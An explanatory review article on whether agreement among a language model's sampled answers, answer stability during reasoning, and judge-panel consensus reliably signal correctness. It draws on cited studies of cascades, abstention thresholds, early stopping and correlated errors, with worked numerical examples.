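In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over when the cheap model's answers disagree. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tests a version that draws five samples and passes the question to the expensive model if the samples' semantic entropy is above a threshold. *DART* (2026) applies the same idea within one model. The model writes two drafts without extended reasoning, and the system accepts the answer if they agree and switches extended reasoning on if they don't.

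Even two matching drafts are strong evidence that an answer is right if the model is usually right and its errors vary. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 1% of the time, two matching drafts are right 99.9% of the time.

The results of routing by agreement are mixed. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), the system drew five samples for each of 500 questions that require combining several facts, and rerouted the 45.4% with low agreement. It got 55.2% of answers exactly right, 2.8 percentage points more than when it rerouted the same number of questions at random. Ding found no benefit on GPQA-Diamond, where a cascade that used agreement scored 30.36% and random routing scored 30.34%. Perfect routing would have scored 44%, so a useful signal could have improved the result substantially. Using the mid-priced model for every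 question beat the cascade.

Agreement also works less well when software can't easily tell whether two answers are equivalent, as when two programs look very different but do the same thing. In *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026), using eight samples improved routing by agreement on MATH-500, but not on two datasets where the model had to write database queries or code.

Another drawback is the extra computation. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a cascade of this kind generates all the small model's samples for every question, including the questions it then passes on. OATML estimated that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation in total as a single answer.

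A model can also learn to judge whether it can solve a problem before trying. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B to decide whether to solve a mathematics problem itself or hand it over. They scored the decisions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the problems the model could solve and those it could not. The trained model scored 0.80 and used about 151 tokens per decision. Semantic entropy scored 0.75. Agreement among sampled answers scored 0.78 without any training, but it required five full answers to every problem.

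### Declining to answer

A system can also refuse to answer when its samples disagree too much. The developer chooses the threshold, usually by using questions with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one method. For each possible threshold, the developer measures the error rate among the answers the system would give and adds a margin for chance. The developer then uses the most permissive threshold that still meets the target error rate.

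No threshold can separate answers that have the same score. Suppose 60 of 100 questions have a semantic entropy of zero, and the model is wrong on 12 of those 60. Even the strictest threshold lets all 60 through, so the error rate can't go below 20% unless the system refuses every question.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in practice. Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA looked respectable, at 0.75 to 0.88. But many of Qwen3-4B's answers, right and wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy-based method could reduce the error rate to 15% while letting the model answer a useful share of the questions.

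Phillips and colleagues got better results by combining entropy with a classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer will be correct. The classifier gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. In a study of four models and five languages, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) also found that detectors using internal activity did better than those comparing samples. Unlike semantic entropy, both kinds of classifier need training questions with known answers.

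## The case for trusting answers that stop changing

Suppose a model works on the committee question, gets 112 and keeps reasoning. It might try its method on a smaller club where it can list every committee, or subtract the all-male committees from the total. Either check would show that the method counts too many committees. If the model had reached 74, the same checks would have confirmed that answer.

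The general argument for trusting a stable answer is that further work could have overturned it, and a wrong answer should be less likely than a right one to survive that work.

The strength of the argument depends on how much more often checks overturn wrong answers than right ones. Suppose 60% of a model's current answers are right, and each check overturns 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. An answer that survives one check is then right with probability (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 67%. This probability rises to 87% after five checks and 97% after ten. If checks overturned right and wrong answers at the same rate, the probability would stay at 60% however many checks the answer survived.

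Developers who want to save computation can rely on the weaker claim that once an answer has stopped changing, more reasoning is unlikely to change it. This can be true even when the answer is wrong. Stopping early then does not reduce accuracy, because the model would have given the same wrong answer at the end.

### Where a chain of reasoning settles

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, measured how early a model's answer stops changing. They took finished reasoning chains from R1-Qwen-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, and cut each chain after every sentence. At each cut they added the token that marks the end of reasoning, which made the model answer at once. The answer has converged at the earliest cut after which it never changes. The convergence ratio is the fraction of the chain's sentences that come before that cut,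 so it is 0.7 if the answer converges after the seventh of ten sentences.

The ratios peaked near 0 on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google, around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. So on the hardest tests, the typical chain had little left to cut once its answer had settled.

*Settle* (2026) reports more optimistic results. In samples from three other open models, 84% to 88% of MATH-500 chains reached a correct answer early and kept it. The median such chain reached that answer after 19% to 32% of its length. Stopping every chain at the ideal point would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 85.6% to 94.4% and cut its tokens by more than half. Most of that accuracy gain disappeared when the token limit was raised from 8,000 to 16,000, so much of it probably came from chains that had hit the lower limit.

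Both measurements rely on information that isn't available to a rule that stops a model while it is still reasoning. Liu and Wang needed the whole chain to know where the answer settled, and *Settle* needed the correct answer as well.

Liu and Wang's simplest rule stops once ten sentences in a row lead to the same answer. These are its results with R1-Qwen-32B:

| Test | Accuracy with the full chain | Accuracy with the rule | Tokens saved |
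|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
| MATH-500 (100 of the problems) | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

The other four models tested also gained accuracy on NaturalQuestions and lost a lot on the three hardest tests. Ten sentences are a small part of an AIME chain, which averaged about 8,500 tokens, so the model can easily repeat an answer for that long and still change it later.

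The gains on NaturalQuestions came partly from stopping the model before it abandoned a correct answer. When asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, the model correctly came up with Moira Kelly but then moved on to Julie Kavner. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in five reasoning models by sampling eight answers at each of several random points in a chain of reasoning. Correctness sometimes fell at later points by more than the randomness of the answers could explain. Further reasoning can therefore make an answer worse, which is a reason to stop early and not to treat every change of answer as a correction.

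Liu and Wang did much better on hard tests by using a small neural network that takes in the model's internal activity after each sentence and predicts whether the answer has settled. They trained it on the model's own final answers, so they needed no answer key. With R1-Qwen-32B on MATH-500, the method used 17% fewer tokens and kept accuracy at 90%.

They also checked by hand where this network stopped on GPQA-Diamond questions for which the full chain had led to the correct answer. It stopped later than necessary on 63.6% of them and at the right moment on 18.2%. On 3%, the answer was correct but the shortened reasoning did not support it. On the remaining 15% or so, the network stopped too soon and the answer was wrong. Liu and Wang's claim of "little or no accuracy drop" fits the trained network fairly well, but not the ten-sentence rule on hard problems.

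### Probing a model while it reasons

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, built a similar rule into Dynasor, a system for running language models on servers. They had noticed that on a 2023 American high-school mathematics contest, a reasoning model wrote a median of 2,700 tokens but could typically give the correct answer after 830. Their method works as follows:

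1. Every 64 tokens or so, the software interrupts the chain with a probe: "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem. Final Answer:".
2. The model fills in an answer. The software records it, deletes the probe and the reply, and lets the reasoning continue as if nothing had happened.
3. The software ignores replies that contain signs of doubt, such as "wait" or "hmm".
4. It looks at a window of the last w answers and computes the fraction that match the newest one. When the fraction reaches a chosen threshold, the software ends the reasoning.

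If the last five probes on the committee question gave 112, 74, 74, 74 and 74, the fraction would be 4/5, or 0.8. With a threshold of 1, the model would continue, then stop if the next probe also gave 74.

Fu and colleagues tested reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on three mathematics tests. The rule saved 11% to 29% of the tokens at the same accuracy, and 53% on the tenth of MATH-500 problems where it helped most. Mo and colleagues point out that these figures don't count the tokens spent on probes. They also searched through 3,520 rules of this kind and found none that met their standards for accuracy and savings.

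Probing takes few tokens when the answer is a number, but it can take many for other tasks. In the coding tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a complete answer averaged about 600 tokens, so they left out methods that compare complete answers.

Fu and colleagues use the name Certaindex for a broader family of certainty scores. For n separate samples, the score is (ln n − H) / ln n, where H is the semantic entropy. It is 1 when all the samples match and 0 when they all differ. If ten samples split into groups of seven, two and one, the score is 0.65. This version measures agreement, although Fu and colleagues present it as a sign that the answer has stabilized. On GSM8K, they checked the score after five samples and stopped if it was at least 0.7. Four matching answers out of five score only 0.69, so all five had to match.

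They also give a proof that stopping a single chain is safe. It assumes that if the probabilities of the possible answers stay the same for long enough, they will stay the same for the rest of the chain. The proof then shows how many probes are enough to detect this, a number that grows in proportion to

(M + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here M is the number of different answers, ε is the error the user will tolerate in the probabilities, and δ is the accepted risk that the error exceeds ε. With M = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 800, and the omitted constants make the number larger. A chain of 16,000 tokens allows only about 250 probes at 64-token intervals. The proof therefore doesn't cover the short windows that people use in practice, and its assumption includes much of what a sceptic would question.

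### Stopping a panel of judges

Developers also use language models as judges, for example to decide which of two chatbot replies is better. In a panel, several judges give verdicts, read one another's reasons and judge again. Each round takes more computation, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

An obvious rule is to stop the debate when all the judges agree. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a more flexible version, in which another model scores how closely the positions align after each round. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) stop the debate when the results no longer change between rounds, whether or not the judges agree.

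They used panels of seven copies of one model. After each round, they counted how many of the seven verdicts on each question were correct, which gave a score from 0 to 7. They then described the scores across all the questions with a statistical model that has three parts:

- **Binomial.** If every judge had the same 50% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others, all seven would be right on only 0.8% of questions.
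- **Beta-Binomial.** Questions differ in difficulty, so this version first draws a chance of being right for each question from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. With α = β = 0.5, the average chance is still 50%, but all seven judges are right on 21% of questions and all seven are wrong on another 21%.
- **Mixture.** Two Beta-Binomials, with a weight for each, can describe a set in which panels do well on some questions and badly on others.

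The mixture is "time-varying" because the software refits it after every round. It estimates how likely each question is to belong to each of the two groups, adjusts the curves to match, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic then measures the largest gap between the fitted curves from successive rounds. For example, if the curve puts 20% of questions below a 0.3 chance of a correct verdict in one round and 24% in the next, the gap at that point is 0.04. The debate stops when the statistic is below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

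Suppose 20 out of 100 panels are split four to three and no judge is changing sides any more. A rule that requires unanimity would run those 20 debates to the round limit. Under Hu and colleagues' rule, the 20 panels contribute the same scores every round. If the other 80 have settled too, the fitted curve stays the same, the gap is zero and the debates end with a majority vote.

The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model they tested.

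| Test | Vote without debate | Three rounds | Stability rule | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% (4 rounds) | 82.3% |
| JudgeBench | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.7% (6 rounds) | 68.1% |
| LLMBar | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.3% (5 rounds) | 81.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% (5 rounds) | 74.3% |
| MLLM-Judge | 68.0% | 68.2% | 68.6% (5 rounds) | 69.3% |
| JudgeAnything | 83.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% (8 rounds) | 85.7% |

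Across all of Hu and colleagues' models and tests, the rule stopped after two to eight rounds and lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy compared with ten rounds. Gemma-3-4B's replies on JudgeBench averaged 174 tokens, so stopping seven judges after five rounds instead of ten saves up to about 6,100 generated tokens per question. But for Gemini, three fixed rounds took even less computation and were almost as accurate. Hu and colleagues write that their rule used fewer rounds than the three-round debate, although their figures show four to eight.

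The threshold also affects when the debate stops. With Gemini on JudgeBench, a threshold of 0.01 never stopped it within ten rounds, while 0.20 stopped it after four.

The rule is also a limited measure of stability. It needs an answer key because its scores count correct verdicts, and it gives one stopping decision for a whole set of questions. A developer could use it on questions with known answers to choose a number of rounds, but not to decide when to stop debating a new question. It can also miss changes that cancel out. If one panel goes from four correct verdicts to three while another goes from three to four, the overall distribution stays the same.

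Hu and colleagues found that most JudgeBench panels ended with either seven correct verdicts or none, and the panels with none were just as settled as those with seven.

### Two assumptions

Surviving repeated checks is a reason to trust an answer only if those checks could have revealed an error. If a model has learned a wrong formula and uses it in every check, the wrong answer will survive them all. The next table returns to the earlier example, in which 60% of answers start out right, and adds a case where half of the wrong answers can never be overturned.

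| Checks survived | Chance the answer is right if checks can catch every error | Chance it is right if they can never catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 63% |
| 5 | 87% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | 64% |
| 20 | over 99% | 52% |

In the last column, the early checks remove most of the errors that the checks can catch. Later checks mainly remove right answers, so an answer that passes more of them is less likely to be right.

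Challenging an answer directly can make errors easier to catch. *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) interrupts a reasoning chain with two probes, one neutral and one stating that the earlier reasoning was wrong. On a set of olympiad problems, the answers to the two probes increasingly matched in chains that ended correctly but kept differing in chains that ended wrongly. This supports the claim that right answers are more stable, at least on average.

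Their stopping rule draws several answers to each probe and combines how much the two sets of answers overlap with how much the model's confidence changes. On three open models, it saved 30% to 40% of the tokens, and overall accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. In the same tests, Dynasor saved 14% to 29% of the tokens and lost 2 to 3.3 points of accuracy.

The argument also assumes that the model had already reached its answer before the probe. A probe makes the model state an answer even if it hasn't reached one, and the model may give the same guess several times in a row. If the reasoning between probes was not about that guess, the model hasn't checked it. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), the first three matching answers in a row were wrong 64% of the time, averaged over 25 combinations of model and test.

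Mo and colleagues tested this assumption by interrupting chains at the same points with two differently worded probes. The answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% in the final third. Many of the early answers therefore depended on the probe's wording.

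## Whether wrong answers scatter or repeat

In the earlier example, a model gave the right answer in 30% of its samples and split the other 70% evenly among ten wrong answers, and a vote over 40 samples was right about 97% of the time. If the model instead gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time and spreads the remaining 25% over many rare ones, the same vote is right only about 13% of the time. That figure falls to about 4% with 100 samples and to less than 1% with 200.

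A single sample is equally accurate in both cases, and only the errors differ. Someone who didn't know the correct answer would probably find the wrong result more convincing, because the winning answer there has about 45% of the votes instead of 30%. The case for trusting agreement therefore depends on how often real models repeat a wrong answer.

### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that repeat in every sample. They took questions that a model had got wrong with greedy decoding and drew 15 more samples for each at a temperature of 0.5. They called the mistake a self-consistent error if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and an inconsistent error if any differed.

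The researchers counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A larger share of the bigger models' mistakes were therefore ones that sampling again can't reveal.

Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

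| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Classifier using the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same classifier combined with one using a second model's activity | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy could hardly have done better at detecting the self-consistent errors, because they all have zero entropy by definition. At best, they tie with correct answers that also have zero entropy, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

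The other methods could have succeeded, so their lower scores are more informative. The classifiers did fairly well, which fits what Phillips and colleagues found for answers with zero entropy. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, also found that classifiers of this kind far outperformed semantic entropy on common misconceptions but only matched it on ordinary questions.

Recent commercial models also repeat errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, many from professional exams. They changed the questions in ten ways, such as shuffling the options, paraphrasing or translating, and wrote three versions for each kind of change. They therefore measured stability under new wording, not agreement between identical calls.

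The models were wrong in 8.7% of cases, where a case is one question with one kind of change. In 60% of the wrong cases, the answers scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1. In 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Raising the threshold above 0.8 excluded few of these errors, because most were perfectly consistent or close to it.

Samples can also repeat a mistake because they all rely on the same faulty source. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a system that answers financial questions from retrieved documents. When the experimenters put wrong figures in the documents, accuracy fell to zero, but agreement among five samples was 0.59, about the same as the 0.55 with correct documents. Checking the answers against the same documents still left 65% of them wrong and unflagged, compared with 23% when the check used an independent source.

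### Voting that lowers accuracy

A wrong answer can also win a vote without appearing in every sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often this makes voting worse than taking a single sample. Using two small models without extended reasoning, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote on each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions.

Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions with Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% with Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

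Both results are possible because there were many modest losses and a few large gains. Here is an invented test of ten questions with four options each:

| Questions | Correct in one sample | Correct in a 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Six where one wrong option has 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Three where each wrong option has 20% | 40% | 95% |
| One that the model always gets right | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all ten | 34% | 39% |

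Voting lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions but raises the average by about five points. If a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the correct one has a probability below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy by less than 50 points. A correct answer that leads with only 40% can gain almost 60 points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while the largest gains were 66 and 70.

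The number of questions that got worse overstates the harm voting does to the total score, because a drop from 2% to zero counts the same as a drop from 40% to zero. The number is also naturally high for weak models. A model that knew nothing but had a favourite option on every question would favour a wrong one about three quarters of the time, and voting would lower its accuracy on all of those questions. Llama-3-8B scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its 65.7% is not surprising and is weaker evidence than the Qwen result.

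Still, the total score would rise a lot if a developer could tell which questions to vote on. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question gave scores of 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are a few points too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score the results.

Agreement among samples didn't identify the questions on which voting does harm. Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the most common answer if at least six of them give it, and otherwise takes a 64-sample vote. The rule scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as always voting with 64 samples, but used 63% and 71% as many samples, respectively.

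### Extended reasoning makes errors more alike

A model that reasons at length makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without extended reasoning. Both modes use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so differences in training or size can't explain a difference between the modes.

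Althoubi measured how often wrong answers match with a collision index:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples for one question, and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. The sum runs over all wrong answers. The index is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random without replacement, give the same answer.

Suppose that of eight samples for the committee question, two end in the correct answer, 74, four end in 112, and two end in 80. The index for the six wrong samples is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. It would be 1 if all six gave 112, and 0 if all six gave different answers. The calculation excludes correct samples, so a model can become more accurate without changing its index.

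Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five tests, including AMC, another American mathematics contest. The table gives the average index with reasoning off and then on, for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Qwen3-32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
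| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in a thousand times. They are not fully independent, because two related models answered the same questions. Chance could also explain four of the ten differences individually, so the consistent direction across both models is better evidence than the individual differences.

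Another possible explanation is that reasoning leaves only the hardest questions wrong, and that errors on hard questions repeat more anyway. To check this, Althoubi looked only at questions where each mode gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine usable comparisons, by a median of 0.12. The tenth had too few questions.

Althoubi also found that Qwen3-8B gave 339 different answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer different answers even if its mistakes are just as varied. Reasoning plausibly raised the index by removing careless slips, which vary, and leaving misunderstandings that repeat, but the experiment did not test this.

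### Why the damage to voting was small

Repeated errors can hurt voting only on questions where the right answer lacks a majority, and reasoning made those questions rarer. The share of questions with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, a factor of 2.7. It fell in all ten comparisons, though only by a factor of about 1.4 on GPQA-Diamond. These shares include questions with no correct samples, where no vote could find the answer.

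The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, an eight-sample vote raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on, and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off. Voting removed just under a third of the errors in both modes. The accuracy gain was about three times as large with reasoning off because the model started with three times as many errors.

Althoubi also looked at questions where some, but fewer than half, of the samples were correct. The correct answer won the vote on 9.8% of these with four reasoning models and on 14.4% with four models that answered without extended reasoning. The difference fits the idea that repeated errors hurt voting, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

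Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split a model's error into bias, which comes from consistently favouring wrong answers, and variance, which comes from giving different answers on different runs. Across the models and tasks they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. On a single question, the longer half of the samples also varied more than the shorter half.

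These results are compatible with Althoubi's, partly because variance includes changes between right and wrong answers. A model that answers 74 half the time and 112 the other half has a collision index of 1, since its wrong answers always match, but half of its squared error is variance. The comparisons also differ, since Althoubi switched reasoning on or off, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared long and short reasoning in models already using it. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, variance made up less of the error.

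Hägele and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although that second trend was noisy. So the pattern that Tan and colleagues found on science and trivia questions may not hold for harder tasks.

### Weighting votes by confidence

If wrong answers get the most votes, a natural remedy is to weight each sample by the model's confidence. Suppose three samples end in 112 with a confidence of 0.3 each, and two end in 74 with a confidence of 0.6 each. An ordinary vote returns 112 by three to two, but a weighted vote returns 74 by 1.2 to 0.9.

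*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time. An ordinary vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but a vote that gives correct samples twice the weight of wrong ones needs fewer than ten.

For confidence-weighted voting to work, correct samples must receive more weight than wrong samples for the same question. It isn't enough for the model to be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, because a vote only compares samples for one question.

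Bahuguna compared the confidence of correct and wrong samples from Qwen2.5-7B, both across the whole test and within single questions. Confidence was the gap in log-probability between the option letter the model chose and the next most likely letter. Across the whole test, 82% of correct samples and 76% of wrong ones had a gap above 10 nats, or odds of more than 20,000 to one. Within a single question, correct samples had no detectable advantage. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer typically had a gap of at least 20 nats. The model's reasoning had probably settled the choice before it wrote the letter.

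Althoubi tested seven methods of weighted voting on eight models and five test sets, giving 280 combinations. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, answer length and the number of hedging words, and one method combined several signals. None of the combinations was significantly better than an ordinary vote after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and ordinary votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, so even a real advantage for weighting would have changed the total score very little. Where the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

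In the combined method, a high probability for the answer's tokens counted in favour of Qwen3-8B's answer with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. A developer who tuned the weights in one mode could therefore make results worse in the other.

Other experiments have had more success. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that also uses changes in confidence during the reasoning, which improved on ordinary voting by 5.4% on average, with particularly large gains on AIME 2025. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) describes a filter that discards low-confidence samples before the vote, keeping only the top 10% in its strictest setting. Althoubi tested neither approach and used only eight samples per question, too few for a filter that strict. The 280 failures are good evidence against simple weights in small votes, but they don't rule out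 every use of confidence.

### How much a fixed preference explains

Wrong samples may match simply because the model prefers a particular wrong answer to that question, so that independent draws keep producing it. They may also match because something affects a whole batch, such as a prompt that leads every sample in it towards the same mistake. In their study of wrong votes, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the agreement a fixed preference could produce alone:

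1. Set aside one batch of samples in which a wrong answer won the vote.
2. Use the other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer.
3. Simulate new batches by drawing answers independently at those rates, and keep the batches in which a wrong answer wins.
4. Divide the average agreement share in the simulated batches by the average in the real ones.

If wrong votes had an average agreement share of 70% in reality and 63% in the simulation, a fixed preference would reproduce 90% of the agreement. These are the actual ranges across models and prompts:

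| Models | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Five open models | 100–101% | 101–106% |

The figures above 100% come from estimating each preference from only three other batches. Random variation in a small sample makes preferences look stronger than they are. When Zhang and colleagues simulated data with known preferences, they found an excess of about the same size.

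They also simulated wrong samples that scattered evenly over the wrong answers. For the GPT-4.1 models, this simulation reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement. Both tests therefore show that these models' errors are far from evenly scattered.

Zhang and colleagues call agreement "mechanical" when it comes from a model's fixed preference for one answer. This agreement can do harm, because when the preferred answer is wrong, a vote over more samples returns it more reliably.

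The remaining gap for GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret because its samples came from Ding's course, where people wrote their own prompts, while each open model answered under one fixed procedure. If a prompt changes which answer the model tends to give, batches from other people will predict a given batch poorly. The gap could therefore come from the models, the prompts or both. When Zhang and colleagues let these tendencies vary between batches, simulated agreement on AIME rose to between 1.4 and 2.1 times the real figure. Such variation could explain the whole gap, but the simulation overshoots too far to show that it does.

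Difficulty alone does not explain the gap well. The largest open model, Qwen3.5-122B, was right in 22% of its AIME samples, within the range for the GPT-4.1 models, but a fixed preference still explained all of its agreement on wrong answers.

The method also doesn't identify where the preferences come from. Tan and colleagues suggest two possible sources, widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases that models pick up in later training.

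### Errors shared between models

If one model repeats a mistake because of its own biases, a different model might not make it. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This low overlap is why a second model's internal activity helped them detect mistakes.

Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong.

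| Leaderboard | Models | Average match when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer who combines the best models from different companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

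These figures are compatible with the 9.6%. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question offered a short list of wrong options. Tan and colleagues included questions that the larger Llama model got right, asked for open-ended answers, and required the second model to repeat the mistake in every sample.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 and found 159 cases in which both were consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the models failed independently. Some excess is normal, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. But a developer who checks one model against the other would miss those cases.

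In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had answered correctly.

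Manrique and colleagues give no baseline for the 87% figure. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it would be high even without shared misconceptions. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 67%. The questions also account for some of the shared errors. Several of the hardest relied on a document the models had not seen or on a recent ruling, and one had an option that contradicted itself.

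Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting "does not help" is too strong. The vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6% and beat 11 of them. Voting would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best, though someone who did would have had no reason to run the other 14.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, made this comparison more systematically, using every group of three from 30 models on MMLU-Pro. The vote beat the group's best member in only 10% of the 4,060 groups. That test favours the single model, because Kim used the same questions to identify the best member and to score it. When Kim picked the best member using half the questions and scored it on the other half, the vote won in about 19% of groups.

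In every group, the best member got some questions wrong that another member got right. After accounting for the members' accuracy, Kim found that groups with more shared errors gained less from voting. The effect was modest, and its size depended on which models and questions Kim included.

### Where agreement still helps

Defenders of agreement can accept all of these findings and still argue that agreement is informative on average. In Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3, the AUROC of agreement was between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500 and between 0.81 and 0.89 on the other four tests combined. When most samples were correct, voting returned a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time.

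Low AUROCs on multiple-choice tests can also make agreement look less useful than it is. If a model guesses, nothing in its samples can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi calculated how much this limits AUROC for a model that either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions right. If it fits that description, it knew about 18% of the answers, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No signal could then have an AUROC above 0.735, so the actual AUROC of 0.605 is less poor than it first appears.

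The finance results show how agreement can be informative on average and still miss most errors. Out of every 1,000 cases in the study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, a filter that requires a consistency of at least 0.8 would sort them roughly as follows:

| | Cases | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the filter | 897 | 52 | 5.8% |
| Rejected by the filter | 103 | 35 | 34% |
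| All cases | 1,000 | 87 | 8.7% |

Accepting only consistent answers lowers the error rate by a third. A rejected answer is almost six times as likely to be wrong as an accepted one, so the filter is also useful for deciding what to check first. But someone who checks only the rejected answers will miss 52 of the 87 wrong ones, mostly because the filter accepts nearly all answers.

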